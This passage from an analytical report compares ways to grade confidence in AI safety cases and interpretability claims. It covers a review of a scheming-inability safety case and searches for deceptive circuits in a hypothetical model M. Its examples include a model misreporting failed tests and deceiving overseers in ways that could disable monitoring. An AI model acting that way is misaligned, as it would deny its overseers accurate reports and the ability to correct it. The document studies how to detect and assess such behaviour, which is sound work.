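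A thorough safety case can therefore score worse than a less detailed one because it spells out more of its assumptions. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors raise the figure for steps with especially strong justification, but this makes the result depend heavily on the assessor. They attach little meaning to the absolute numbers and recommend using them to compare versions of an argument or find its weak points.

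### A cyber-misuse example

Barrett and colleagues applied these rules to part of a safety case about cyber misuse. The claim was that a developer would detect a new type of cyberattack and take its AI system offline within seven days. The claim depended on seven components, and they assigned made-up probabilities to these.

| Step | Claim, given its evidence | Side-claim about the evidence |
|---|---|---|
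| Monitoring detects the attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Staff revise the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The developer takes the system offline within one more day | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The seventh component, at 0.8, was a side-claim that these steps follow one another without delay. Multiplying all seven numbers gives 0.17. The sum-of-doubts method subtracts the total doubt, 1.5, from 1, which gives a lower bound of −0.5. Barrett and colleagues round this up to zero.

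They then asked how sure a developer would have to be about each component to reach 95% for the whole claim. If the developer is equally confident in all seven, each needs about 99.3% under either rule, because the 5% of permitted doubt leaves about 0.7% for each. That level of confidence would be extremely hard to justify for a claim about human behaviour, such as executives agreeing to shut down a commercially important system within a day. A full safety case would have many more components, so each would need even higher confidence.

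The method was more useful for choosing which doubts to investigate. One defeater was that conventional cyberattacks have sometimes gone undetected for weeks. Barrett and colleagues assumed that refuting it would raise confidence in the monitoring from 0.6 to 0.85, which would raise overall confidence from 0.17 to 0.25. Another defeater was that executives might ignore the shutdown procedure under pressure. Refuting that one would raise overall confidence only to 0.20. The first would also take less effort to investigate, so they ranked it higher.

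This ranking assumes that refuting a defeater raises confidence. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether it should, or should only restore the confidence people had before they thought of the defeater. If every refutation raised confidence, a developer could improve its score by inventing weak defeaters and refuting them.

To get the probabilities, Barrett and colleagues used a panel of 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small, older OpenAI model, with roles such as economist or policy analyst. The instances estimated how likely each defeater was to be valid, saw a summary of one another's answers, and revised their estimates, for up to five rounds. Repeated runs gave similar results, such as 71% (plus or minus 6 points) for the worry that cyber risks would outpace monitoring. This makes the estimates easier for outsiders to reproduce. But copies of one model probably share many blind spots,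 so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

Safety practitioners are mostly sceptical of quantified confidence. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed it negatively and only one positively.

Barrett and colleagues propose a diagram for executives deciding whether to deploy a model. It shows at least four things separately: the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement, and the numerical confidence. The evidence and agreement categories resemble the climate panel's, but "agreement" is stricter here because it requires a thorough review by people with different incentives, such as regulators. In their example, the numerical confidence is low, and they expect executives to ask why. Showing these separately seems better than giving a single overall grade, which could hide the conflict between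 a carefully reviewed argument and a very low number.

They would describe a risk only as a 10% chance of harm, whereas the climate panel suggests also giving the 90% chance of safety. They also want developers to test any design on its intended audience in a randomised trial.

### Counting doubts and stating ignorance

Reviewers can use eliminative argumentation to express confidence without probabilities. Francis Bacon suggested in 1620 that scientists establish a theory by refuting the reasons why it might be false, and Weinstock, Goodenough and Klein adapted this idea for safety cases. Reviewers list the defeaters they can identify and become more confident as they eliminate them. If the reviewers of M identify ten defeaters and eliminate eight, they report "eight out of ten".

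This doesn't mean that the claim is 80% likely to be true, since the two remaining defeaters could be the most serious. The score also falls to eight out of eleven if someone thinks of an eleventh defeater, even though the reviewers now understand the case better. A developer could raise the score by listing trivial variations of a defeater that it can easily refute. Bloomfield and Rushby compare defeaters to the hazards that engineers look for in a physical system. Reviewers judge a hazard analysis by its method and how diligently the engineers carried it out, not by the number of hazards found. The count is therefore most useful if readers can also see the full list of defeaters.

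Another option is to state belief, disbelief and ignorance separately. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains this with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Your belief in rolling a star is 1/6 because you know one side has a star, your disbelief is 2/6 because you know two don't, and your ignorance is 3/6 because you haven't seen the other three. You could write this as [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The plausibility of a star is 4/6, because only two sides rule it out. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, since one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

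A single probability can hide large differences in knowledge. Lohn gives two sets of numbers for an AI catastrophe that both imply a probability of 25%:

| Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.997 |

Someone who gives the first set claims to know the subject thoroughly, while someone who gives the second has hardly any evidence either way. For the claim that M contains a deceptive circuit, an auditor might report 0.05 for, 0.55 against and 0.40 unknown. Readers could see that a deceptive circuit remained 45% plausible, mostly because of what the auditor didn't know. If they saw only the implied probability of about 8% (0.05 divided by 0.60), they might think the audit had settled the question. But the auditor would still have to justify the 0.40, which might be no easier than choosing a probability.

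Combining several people's numbers can also go badly wrong. Dempster-Shafer theory, the mathematics behind belief and plausibility, has a standard rule for combining evidence that discards contradictory combinations. Suppose one reviewer is 99% sure that a fault is in component A and gives component C the other 1%. A second reviewer is 99% sure that it is in B and also gives C 1%. C is the only component both reviewers consider possible, so the rule assigns complete certainty to C, even though both considered it very unlikely.

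According to Bloomfield and Rushby's summary, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve proposals in their NASA memorandum, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Five used Dempster-Shafer theory or something similar, five used Bayesian networks, which link claims through conditional probabilities, and two used other methods. The inventors had typically illustrated their method with one example where the answer looked right. Graydon and Holloway altered the inventors' examples and showed that every method could produce an implausible result. They concluded that such methods need more validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

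Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the methods failed because they tried to judge soundness and confidence at the same time, which Assurance 2.0 avoids. The explanation is reasonable, but in 2022 Bloomfield and Rushby had not yet tried their own rules on Graydon and Holloway's examples. Passing that test would show only that the rules avoid some known mistakes, not that claims given 90% confidence turn out to be true nine times out of ten.

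### What outsiders have found in AI safety cases

Feakins and colleagues (2026) argue that AI safety researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. One of their examples is a published template for the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. They object that the template includes evidence for this claim but no argument connecting the two. Barrett and colleagues' seven components come from their expansion of the same template, which shows how many assumptions such an argument can involve.

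Feakins and colleagues also object that AI developers focus too much on the moment of deployment. Aerospace engineers test how engines cope with bird strikes, but they also explain how their decisions throughout development reduced the chance of harm. By contrast, many AI safety cases conclude that a model is safe because the developer looked for problems at the end and didn't find any. Feakins and colleagues warn that this could lead to "paper safety", where the document only confirms a decision the developer has already made.

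A claim that M has no deceptive circuit is open to this criticism if it rests only on a search of the finished model. The developer could strengthen it by explaining why M's training was unlikely to produce such a circuit, as Anthropic tries to do for severe misalignment in Claim 3.3. But AI developers know much less than aerospace engineers about how their decisions affect the result. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) points out that engineers show that a system meets its specification largely by understanding how it works, which is seldom feasible for learned behaviour.

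An outside team has tested one of these safety cases in detail. In 2025, Google DeepMind published an argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It argued that a misaligned model would need both situational awareness and the stealth of a top human expert to cause such harm, and that tests indicated Gemini lacked at least one of these.

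Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, reviewed it using Assurance 2.0. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They found several defeaters that affected the scope of the case:

- Harm: the case did not define "severe harm". Google DeepMind had elsewhere described it as incidents serious enough to "significantly harm humanity", but the reviewers wanted the case to make clear what scale of harm it covered. They chose their own definition, which was losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident.
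- System: it was unclear whether the case covered only the language model or also its tools, memory and safeguards.
- Setting: "internal deployment" could mean use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.
- Causes: it was unclear whether the case covered mistakes, or people misusing a model that was also scheming.
- Duration: the case did not specify what would make it invalid, although AI developers are actively trying to improve some of the abilities that Gemini was supposed to lack.

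These defeaters show that two people could accept the same conclusion and disagree about what it allowed Google to do, though none shows that Gemini was dangerous. Letting a small research group use the bare model would require a very different level of assurance from letting 185,000 employees use it with powerful tools.

Other defeaters challenged the argument itself. Google DeepMind had claimed that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers answered with two accidents that required no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. In August 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes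 and cost over $460 million.

Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so only CrowdStrike is a counterexample, but one is enough to refute the claim as written. Google DeepMind could weaken the claim to say that people under ordinary oversight rarely cause severe harm, though it would then need evidence of how rarely.

The reviewers also weighed the test results with confirmation measures, but reported their judgements in words rather than numbers because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. They found "moderate" confirmation that Gemini lacked top-level stealth on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed, and only "weak" confirmation that it lacked the stealth that would matter in deployment. They reached the same pair of judgements about situational awareness. For both capabilities, the tests were the same,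 but the claim about deployment got a lower grade because it was broader. The two people who did this work found the process valuable but did not find its outputs directly useful.

The review also has limits. The reviewers worked mainly from public documents, so Google DeepMind may have answered some of their questions elsewhere. METR's reviewers, by contrast, read an internal version of Anthropic's report. The Google DeepMind reviewers also judged the case by the standards for a real deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether the company had used it for one or published it only as research. Bloomfield helped write both Assurance 2.0 and the review, so the review isn't an independent test of the method.

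Google DeepMind listed some defeaters itself and described them as important, but maintained that its argument would hold for the near future. The reviewers assumed that it had accepted these defeaters as residual risks. Assurance 2.0 requires an estimate of such risks and an explanation of why they are acceptable, but Google DeepMind gave neither. The reviewers did not assess confidence in the case because those defeaters were still open and the argument was not yet sound.

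## Which scheme suits which interpretability claim?

The climate panel, the cancer agency and the developers of GRADE designed their schemes for different kinds of claims, and interpretability claims differ from one another too. Suppose M's developer wants to put four of them in its safety case, with this made-up evidence:

- The circuit claim is "circuit C produces refusals". Disabling C cuts M's refusals of harmful requests from 80% to 15%, while disabling equally many random components changes almost nothing. Two outside teams found the same with their own requests.
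- The probe claim is "this probe catches at least 95% of deceptive answers of type T". In a type T answer, M reports that a test passed just after noting in its written reasoning that it failed. The probe flagged all 59 examples in a test set.
- The suppression claim is "suppressing feature F does not change how often M refuses". A feature is a pattern in the activations that researchers link to a concept. M refused 800 of 1,000 harmful requests normally, and 800 of another 1,000 with F suppressed.
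- The no-circuit claim is "M contains no deceptive circuit". The developer's search caught 30 of 30 planted circuits and found nothing in M.

The table gives the strongest wording each scheme seems to allow. None of the schemes has rules for neural networks, so some cells are a matter of judgement.

| Claim | Climate panel | Cancer agency | GRADE | Safety case with defeaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
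| Circuit | C produces refusals of requests like these (high confidence) | Group 1: C can produce refusals | Disabling C causes an important drop in refusals (high) | Accepted for requests like these. Open doubt: C may include parts that refusals don't need |
| Probe | Extremely likely (95–100%) to catch at least 95% of answers like the test examples | No group applies | The probe likely catches at least 95% of type T answers (moderate) | Accepted for answers like the test examples. Open doubt: M may word its reasoning differently in use |
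| Suppression | Virtually certain (99–100%) that refusals change by less than 5 points | Group 3: not classifiable | Suppressing F has little or no effect on refusals (high, if changes under 5 points don't matter) | Accepted for changes of 5 points or more. Open doubt: another part of M may compensate |
| No circuit | Limited evidence, low agreement, with no likelihood | Group 3: not classifiable | No grade as written. With a threshold: M may deceive its overseers too rarely to matter (low) | Not accepted. Open doubt: natural circuits may not resemble planted ones |

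### The claims that researchers can test directly

The circuit claim is the easiest to grade, because researchers can switch C off and see whether M still refuses. In GRADE, randomised trials start at "high" because patients don't choose their own treatment. Similar reasoning favours an experiment in which researchers choose what to disable. The comparison with random components also makes it unlikely that M stopped refusing merely because of the amount of damage.

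Two outside teams agree with the developer, which supports a rating of "high confidence" on the climate panel's scale. But *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed interpretability studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study later showed that both were partly right but had used methods whose results could not be compared directly. If the developer and both outside teams used the same method, their agreement may therefore be a weak check on the claim.

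Lan and colleagues suggest four tests for a claimed circuit. First, the circuit should preserve the behaviour when researchers route the model's computation through it. Second, changes inside the circuit should affect the behaviour, and changes outside it should not. Third, the circuit should contain no unnecessary components. Fourth, the explanation should hold on different kinds of input. The developer's experiment mostly addresses the second test, so the last column lists a doubt about unnecessary components.

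The cancer agency's wording is weaker than it looks. A Group 1 classification would mean that C can produce refusals, but not that C produces most of them or that M has no other way to refuse.

The number of examples matters for the probe claim. A probe that catches exactly 95% of type T answers would catch 59 out of 59 just under 5% of the time. A reviewer who first treated every catch rate as equally likely would, after seeing 59 out of 59, be about 95% sure that the true rate is at least 95%, which is just enough for "extremely likely". If the probe had caught 190 of 200, its measured rate would be 95%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 91% to 97%, which wouldn't support "at least 95%".

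*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government's innovation department (ISED), proposes that almost all evaluations include such intervals. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval of 74% to 89%.

The probe's two grades differ because the claims differ. The climate panel's wording covers only answers like the test examples. The GRADE wording covers all type T answers, as the original claim did, and gets a lower grade because M's answers in real use may not look like the examples. The developer could make the narrower or the broader claim in either scheme. None of the cancer agency's groups fits the probe, because they classify whether something can cause harm, not how well a detector works.

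A probe that flags every answer would meet the claim of catching at least 95% of deceptive ones. No scheme would reveal this problem, so the developer has to add a false alarm rate to the claim before anyone grades it.

The rating of the suppression claim depends on how large a change the developer will ignore. M refused equally often in both groups of 1,000 requests, but the confidence interval for the difference is about plus or minus 3.5 percentage points. If changes under 5 points don't matter, GRADE reviewers would have no reason to lower the rating for imprecision, and there is an over 99% chance that the true change is within that limit, which is "virtually certain". If the limit is 2 points, the chance falls to about 74%, which is only "likely", and reviewers would lower the GRADE rating too. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 2 points would take about 3,100 requests per group.

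Even a very precise result doesn't show that F plays no part in refusals. Lan and colleagues point to the "Hydra effect", in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers disable one. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) recommends that every scientific claim come with a "paired non-claim", a stronger statement that the evidence does not support. Here the developer would write, "Suppressing F changes refusals by less than 5 points. This does not show that F plays no part in them."

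### The 30 planted circuits in likelihood terms

The table gives no likelihood for the no-circuit claim. Calculating one with Bayes' rule requires a prior and the search's miss rate for circuits that nobody planted, and the developer knows neither.

After catching 30 out of 30 planted circuits, a reviewer might use an average estimate of the miss rate (3%) or the cautious upper bound (9.5%). A reviewer who thinks half of natural circuits look nothing like the planted ones might use 50%, and one who thinks all of them look nothing like the planted ones would use 100%. The table shows the climate panel's term for the chance that M still has a deceptive circuit, assuming no false alarms.

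| Assumed miss rate | 1% prior | 10% prior | 50% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Exceptionally unlikely (0.03%) | Exceptionally unlikely (0.3%) | Extremely unlikely (3%) |
| 9.5% | Exceptionally unlikely (0.1%) | Extremely unlikely (1.04%) | Very unlikely (9%) |
| 50% | Exceptionally unlikely (0.5%) | Very unlikely (5%) | On the border of "unlikely" and "about as likely as not" (33%) |
| 100% | Exceptionally unlikely (1%) | Very unlikely (10%) | About as likely as not (50%) |

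A reviewer who starts at 1% can use the panel's strongest term, "exceptionally unlikely", in every row, including the one where the search is useless. A reader who sees only that term can't tell whether the search contributed anything. For a reviewer who starts at 50%, the same perfect score could support anything from "extremely unlikely" to "about as likely as not".

The panel's rules prevent most of this trouble. Authors normally need at least high confidence in a finding before they give a likelihood, and nobody has good grounds for choosing one cell over the others. The developer should instead report limited evidence and low agreement. The evidence is one search that the developer has tested only on planted circuits, and researchers haven't settled how far results on planted faults carry over to natural ones.

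A developer could still publish the whole table, so that any argument would be about the prior or the miss rate rather than the word.

### Why a clean search doesn't fit a hazard group

Suppose the search had found that M misleads its overseers when a certain set of components is active and stops when researchers disable them, and an outside team had reproduced the result. The developer could then put M in the equivalent of Group 1 without knowing how often those components are active. Hazard groups therefore suit the "narrow incrimination" that Google DeepMind's interpretability team prefers.

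A clean search would leave M in Group 3, the same group as a model that nobody has searched. Searching could therefore make a model's label worse but never better, so a developer who cared mainly about the label would do best not to look. This is less of a problem for the cancer agency, because manufacturers don't choose which chemicals it evaluates. AI developers, however, mostly decide how closely to examine their own models.

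An AI version of the scheme would need at least two labels where the agency has one. "Not searched" would cover models that nobody has examined. "Searched, nothing found" would include the method's name and its record of detecting planted faults. This label would describe the developer's search without implying that M is safe.

### Adding a threshold to the claim

GRADE's "little or no effect" target needs a threshold, but the claim "M contains no deceptive circuit" can't have one, because a single deceptive circuit would refute it, however rarely that circuit operated.

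The developer could claim instead that M deceives its overseers in fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers in ordinary use. Reviewers could test this by checking a random sample. If they checked 30,000 answers and found no deception, the 95% upper bound on the deception rate would be 1 in 10,000. If their method missed 40% of deceptive answers, they would need to check about 50,000 to get the same bound. A company that processes a million messages a day could collect samples this large.

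The rewritten claim is testable because it is weaker. M could satisfy it and still contain a circuit that operates only when M reads one forty-character string, since such a circuit could fall well below the threshold. The claim is also about M's behaviour, so interpretability would matter only as a way to detect deceptive answers. The only evidence is the 30 planted circuits, with no sample of real answers. That evidence is indirect and sparse, so "low" seems the highest rating GRADE's reviewers could give it.

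Counting deceptive answers also treats them all alike. A thousand false reports about minor tests might do less harm than one lie that gets M's monitoring switched off. GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* partly addresses this by requiring reviewers to rate certainty separately for each important outcome. The developer could set a threshold of 1 in 10,000 for minor deception and a far lower one for deception that could disable oversight. But the lower threshold would need a far larger sample, and if it were one in a billion, reviewers would have to check about three billion answers.

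### What a list of doubts adds

Readers can tell from a grade of "low" that they should be careful, but not what they should be careful about. The developer could show them by also listing the open defeaters against its no-circuit claim.

| Doubt | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| The search covered only two thirds of M's layers | Searching the rest |
| One training recipe produced all 30 planted circuits | Testing the search on circuits from other recipes |
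| The developer has updated M since the search | Repeating the search |
| Natural deceptive circuits may not resemble any planted ones | Nobody knows |

The grade might be "low" both when all four doubts are open and when only the last one is left, but the developer's next step would differ. In the first case, the developer has weeks of ordinary work to do, and in the second it needs either a research breakthrough or a safety case that doesn't depend on this claim.

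The list also shows when claims share a doubt. If the developer tested its probe on the same 30 models as its search, the doubt about the training recipe would appear under both claims, and readers would know not to count them as independent. Lan and colleagues propose software to track such dependencies. If an assumption turned out to be false, the software would mark every claim that depended on it as dubious and alert the people following those claims. It could also estimate each claim's probability, but only as a suggestion for people to check.

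Auditors could combine a grade with a list of doubts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for how confident an outside auditor is in its conclusions about a company, from "limited" to "very high", and lists the kinds of problem that an audit at each level can't detect. At the lowest level, auditors might spend a few weeks testing a system from the outside. They could conclude that they had found no evidence that it reliably helps with novel cyberattacks, and readers would know that such an audit can't detect deliberate concealment by the company. Every audit at a given level has the same list, so auditors of M would still have to add the doubts specific to M.

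### A likelihood and a certainty level together

Many risk scientists would have the developer accompany each probability with a judgement of whether the knowledge behind it is strong, moderate or weak. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports some consensus in the field on this practice. The judgement rates the knowledge available, not the quality of the assessment. A careful assessment of scarce data still rests on weak knowledge, even though it may be better than a careless assessment of plentiful data.

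AI evaluators often report neither. Wilson and colleagues examined 21 common metrics for testing the fairness of hiring tools and found that only one could express uncertainty as a probability. Researchers gave no estimate of variability for 75% of the results.

The case against pairing a confidence level with a likelihood is that readers mix the two up. *Financial climate risk* (2024) cites a 2007 analysis in which Risbey and Kandlikar warned that combining low confidence with a very high or very low likelihood causes confusion. Their warning would apply to a developer who wrote "a deceptive circuit is exceptionally unlikely (low confidence)". "Exceptionally unlikely" means a probability of at most 1%, but a developer with little basis for its estimate can't have much basis for ruling out 5%. Even the climate panel's own experts gave less extreme probabilities when a finding came with medium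 instead of high confidence.

The developer can avoid such pairs by widening the range until the range is defensible. This is easy for the suppression claim. In "Virtually certain to change refusals by less than 5 points on requests like these (high confidence)", both the likelihood and the confidence level are useful to readers. For the no-circuit claim, the range would have to run from almost zero to about 50% to cover the table's assumptions, so the likelihood would add almost nothing. When the defensible range is that wide, it is better to give only a description of the evidence.

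### Objections to graded labels

Critics could object that grades are falsely precise. In the likelihood table, the boundary between "extremely unlikely" and "exceptionally unlikely" is 1.04%, a figure that depends on a guessed prior. ISED makes a similar point about test scores. If two models score 83 and 87 out of 100, their intervals overlap, and there may be no statistical reason to think one is better.

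Giving a range is a better remedy than dropping the numbers, which would only leave readers with undefined terms like Anthropic's. Wilson and colleagues suggest comparing the ends of the range to familiar events. For example, a probability between 25% and 50% lies between the chance of getting heads on two coin tosses in a row and the chance of getting heads on one. If a range that reflects the assessor's uncertainty is too wide to be useful, the assessor should tell readers so.

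People can also drop a label's qualifications when they repeat it. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) discusses the GPT-4o system card, in which OpenAI rated the model's persuasion risk "Medium". OpenAI had rated the voice version low, and the text version only "marginally" crossed the threshold from low to medium. The card included these details, but Samadi argues that the category can spread more easily than its qualifications.

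UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which summarises discussions among ten governments' AI institutes, recommends headline findings that non-specialists can understand. It also asks evaluators to state uncertainties explicitly when they use results to support claims about the real world. A developer can do both by including the condition in the label. For example, "Found 30 of 30 planted circuits and none in M" is short and would be much harder to misquote than "low risk". Li's paired non-claim also helps, as long as it is in the same sentence or the next one.

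The objection about developers grading their own work is harder to answer, because a company that wants to release a model has a reason to choose the more favorable of two plausible grades. METR has found one of Anthropic's "very low" ratings inadequately supported. Published rules help outsiders spot an overly generous grade, but they don't remove the incentive to give one.

The best available reply is to publish an outside grade next to the developer's. Anthropic did something similar in 2025, when it released its pilot sabotage report with an internal review and an independent one by METR. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that auditors disclose their conflicts of interest and how they are paid. *Frontier AI Auditing* goes further at its two highest levels. For "high assurance", someone other than the audited company must pay the auditors, who would have full access to the company's models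 and use interpretability extensively. In January 2026, the paper described audits at this level as very difficult at best and estimated that they could cost several million dollars a year. Until such audits exist, developers could at least commit to their thresholds before they see the results.

Finally, the field may be too young for fixed grades. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) calls evaluation "critically underdeveloped". Official guidance doesn't yet offer grades for claims like the four above. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a best-practice guide from the same ten institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, leaves out the interpretation of results and tests of how a model is inclined to behave. The institutes also haven't agreed on how flexible report templates should be, and ISED warns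 that overly rigid approaches could encourage gaming.

Lan and colleagues, who cite GRADE as a precedent for auditing interpretability, argue that a young field should start drafting standards early, before its studies become too numerous and varied to organise. They respond to the worry that methods change too fast by saying that general approaches such as activation patching are likely to last. They don't want anyone to trust an audit system until it has been tested and refined in practice. Their position is a good argument for trying out grades on model organisms now, but not for letting a grade decide whether a company releases a model.

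*Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of ways to send different inputs to different AI models or components, is an early example of what to expect when GRADE's reasons for downgrading are adapted for machine-learning research. Claims that one approach performs better than another started at "low" because researchers had chosen their own baselines, and every one ended at "low" or "very low". Grades like these do little to distinguish one claim from another, but readers can take them as a warning not to rely heavily on any of the claims.

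## How would rules for raising and lowering a grade combine?

Two reviewers can agree on every strength and weakness of the evidence about M and still grade it differently. One might let a strong experiment make up for an untested assumption, while the other might refuse to give any grade until someone tests the assumption. A grading scheme therefore needs a list of reasons for raising or lowering a grade and a rule for combining them. Interpretability researchers have drafted parts of the list but have done much less work on the rule.

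### What Lan and colleagues have drafted

Lan and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the field has no widely accepted and consistently enforced way to audit interpretability claims. They offer early examples of guidelines, a scorecard and computed letter grades, mainly to start a discussion.

The guidelines pair common mistakes with checks. If researchers might have picked favourable examples, for instance, auditors ask for results on random or complete data, including the failures. Lan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary study of a model that reads short patient descriptions and flags possible heart attacks. The researchers claim to have found the components that do the reasoning. The auditors inspect the prompts, check the baselines and reproduce the main plots with fresh random seeds, and find no problems. Then they notice that the researchers measured success only by the probability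 of the "urgent" label. When the auditors compare the model's scores for "urgent" and "not urgent" instead, several supposedly important components have no effect or the opposite effect, so they reject the central claim even though the rest of the study was sound.

The scorecard instead has ten items for claims about a minimal circuit, meaning one with no unnecessary components. A language model reads the written explanation and ticks each item for which it finds clear evidence. In Lan and colleagues' example, a toy explanation of a circuit that identifies the recipient in sentences like "John gave a drink to Mary" passes eight items. It fails the other two because it doesn't cover whether the circuit stays the same with different random seeds, or when researchers break ties differently while removing components one by one.

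Lan and colleagues don't convert the ticks into a grade, and a grade of eight out of ten would be misleading. One of the eight ticks only records that the explanation claims a minimal circuit. Others overlap, since a single experiment that disables components could earn the ticks for both "necessity evidence" and "causal validation". The imaginary heart attack study might also do well on such a count, even though its one flaw was enough to invalidate it.

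For the letter grades, Lan and colleagues suggest probabilistic soft logic, which lets statements be partly true, with values from 0 to 1. The inputs include whether the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour and how much performance drops when researchers remove each connection. Weighted rules link these inputs to hidden quantities, such as whether a connection is critical. The software calculates the values that break the rules least, which gives the circuit a minimality score. Thresholds from 0.60 to 0.95 turn the score into a letter from E to A.

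Designers would still have to choose the rules carefully, because a longer checklist would tend to produce worse grades. In this logic, the truth of "A and B" is A + B − 1, or zero if that is negative. This is the sum-of-doubts rule from safety cases in another form. If a designer joined ten requirements with "and", and each was 0.95 true, the combined value would be 0.5, below the lowest threshold.

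Lan and colleagues give no rule weights and no results for this method. The software can learn weights if someone supplies examples with known answers. The InterpBench benchmark might help, because it contains 86 partly artificial networks with known circuits. None of this would show which weights suit a claim about deception.

### Five ways to combine reasons

The schemes that other fields use, together with the rules that AI researchers have proposed, suggest five basic options.

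| Rule | How reviewers get the grade | Existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Adding steps | Each reason moves the grade up or down by a fixed amount | GRADE |
| Lookup table | They rate a few kinds of evidence and look up the combination | IARC's hazard groups |
| Gate | The grade can't pass a set level until the evidence meets a fixed requirement | The causal ladder of Joshi and colleagues, where correlations alone can't support a causal claim |
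| Veto | One open defeater leaves the claim unsupported | Assurance 2.0 |
| Weakest link | They rate each part that the claim needs and take the lowest rating | EBM+ |

A gate and a veto can both stop an otherwise well-supported claim. Developers know about a gate in advance, but a veto can come from a new defeater, which anyone can raise at any time.

METR used a rule close to a veto when it reviewed parts of Anthropic's February risk report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR rated the rigour of each claim and the information behind it. One issue that added meaningful uncertainty, but didn't affect the report's key conclusion, was enough for the label "significant issue(s)". A claim with one issue severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with that conclusion would have received the label "critical issue(s)", which METR didn't use. This rule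 prevents several minor strengths from hiding a serious flaw, but it gives a claim with ten significant issues the same label as a claim with one.

Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" for misalignment risk looks more like adding a step. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic again attributes the move to increased uncertainty after recent incidents. A published rule would also have to specify how much extra uncertainty justifies a one-step change.

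### An illustrative rule set

Suppose reviewers use GRADE's four levels (high, moderate, low and very low) and start every interpretability claim at "moderate". The thresholds in this table are made up, and anyone designing a real scheme would need to test them.

| Reason | When it applies | Move |
|---|---|---|
| Model organisms unlike real cases | The method has never found a fault that nobody planted | Down 1 |
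| Few model organisms | The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is above 10% | Down 1 |
| Unstable results | A new random seed or a comparable method gives a different answer | Down 1 |
| Rival explanation untested | Reviewers can name a plausible rival that nobody has tested | Down 1 |
| Selective reporting | The developer did not publish its plan in advance or report every search | Down 1 |
| Causal intervention | Disabling what the method found removes the fault, and disabling random components doesn't | Up 1 |
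| Known mechanisms recovered | The method finds the right components in networks whose circuits researchers know | Up 1 |
| Agreement between methods | A second method agrees, and it catches at least half of the known faults that the first one misses | Up 1 |

Unstable results are a problem in interpretability. Lin and Liu describe an experiment by Leask and colleagues on sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features. About a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data, so a claim about one of those features could depend on which size the researchers used.

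An untested rival explanation can be just as serious a problem when the results are stable. Lin and Liu put this as "validation is not identification". A high score shows that an explanation fits the tests, but a different explanation might fit them equally well. IARC had a similar problem with DEHP, and raised its classification of DEHP again after evidence of other possible mechanisms emerged.

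Evidence from interventions deserves a higher grade because it rules out some of these rival explanations. Joshi and colleagues note that a probe can read a concept accurately even when pushing the activations along the probe's direction doesn't reliably change the model's behaviour. Researchers can detect this by intervening, but only for the inputs they try.

Catching a planted fault in a model organism wouldn't earn this upgrade, which requires known mechanisms. Someone who plants a fault by training a model knows what the model does, but usually not which components do it. Lan and colleagues recommend testing methods on networks compiled from a written program, so that the correct circuit is known exactly.

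### The 30 planted circuits under each rule

M's developer found all 30 circuits planted in the model organisms and none in M. Suppose the developer wants a grade for the narrower claim that the current release of M has no deceptive circuit that operates on inputs like those from its first month of use. The developer has now searched every layer of that release. It published its plan in advance, and three random seeds gave the same result. Disabling the circuits it had found in the model organisms stopped the deception, while disabling random components made no difference.

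Two weaknesses remain. The search has never found a deceptive circuit that nobody planted. It might also be detecting traces of the narrow training that created the organisms, instead of deception itself, and the developer hasn't tested this.

Reviewers need to fill in the lookup table before they can apply it. In this simple version, a record is "strong" if the upper bound on the miss rate is at most 10%.

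| Record on planted faults | Has found a natural fault | Causal test on organisms | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Yes | Passed | High |
| Strong | Yes | Not passed | Moderate |
| Strong | No | Passed | Moderate |
| Strong | No | Not passed | Low |
| Weak | Either | Either | Very low |

Suppose the gate caps the grade at "very low" for any claim that a natural fault is absent, until the method has found at least one natural fault. The five rules then give these results.

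| Rule | Grade | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Adding steps | Low | Down two for the two weaknesses, up one for the intervention |
| Lookup table | Moderate | Strong record, no natural fault found, causal test passed |
| Gate | Very low | The search has never found a natural fault |
| Veto | None | Nobody has answered the doubt that natural circuits may differ |
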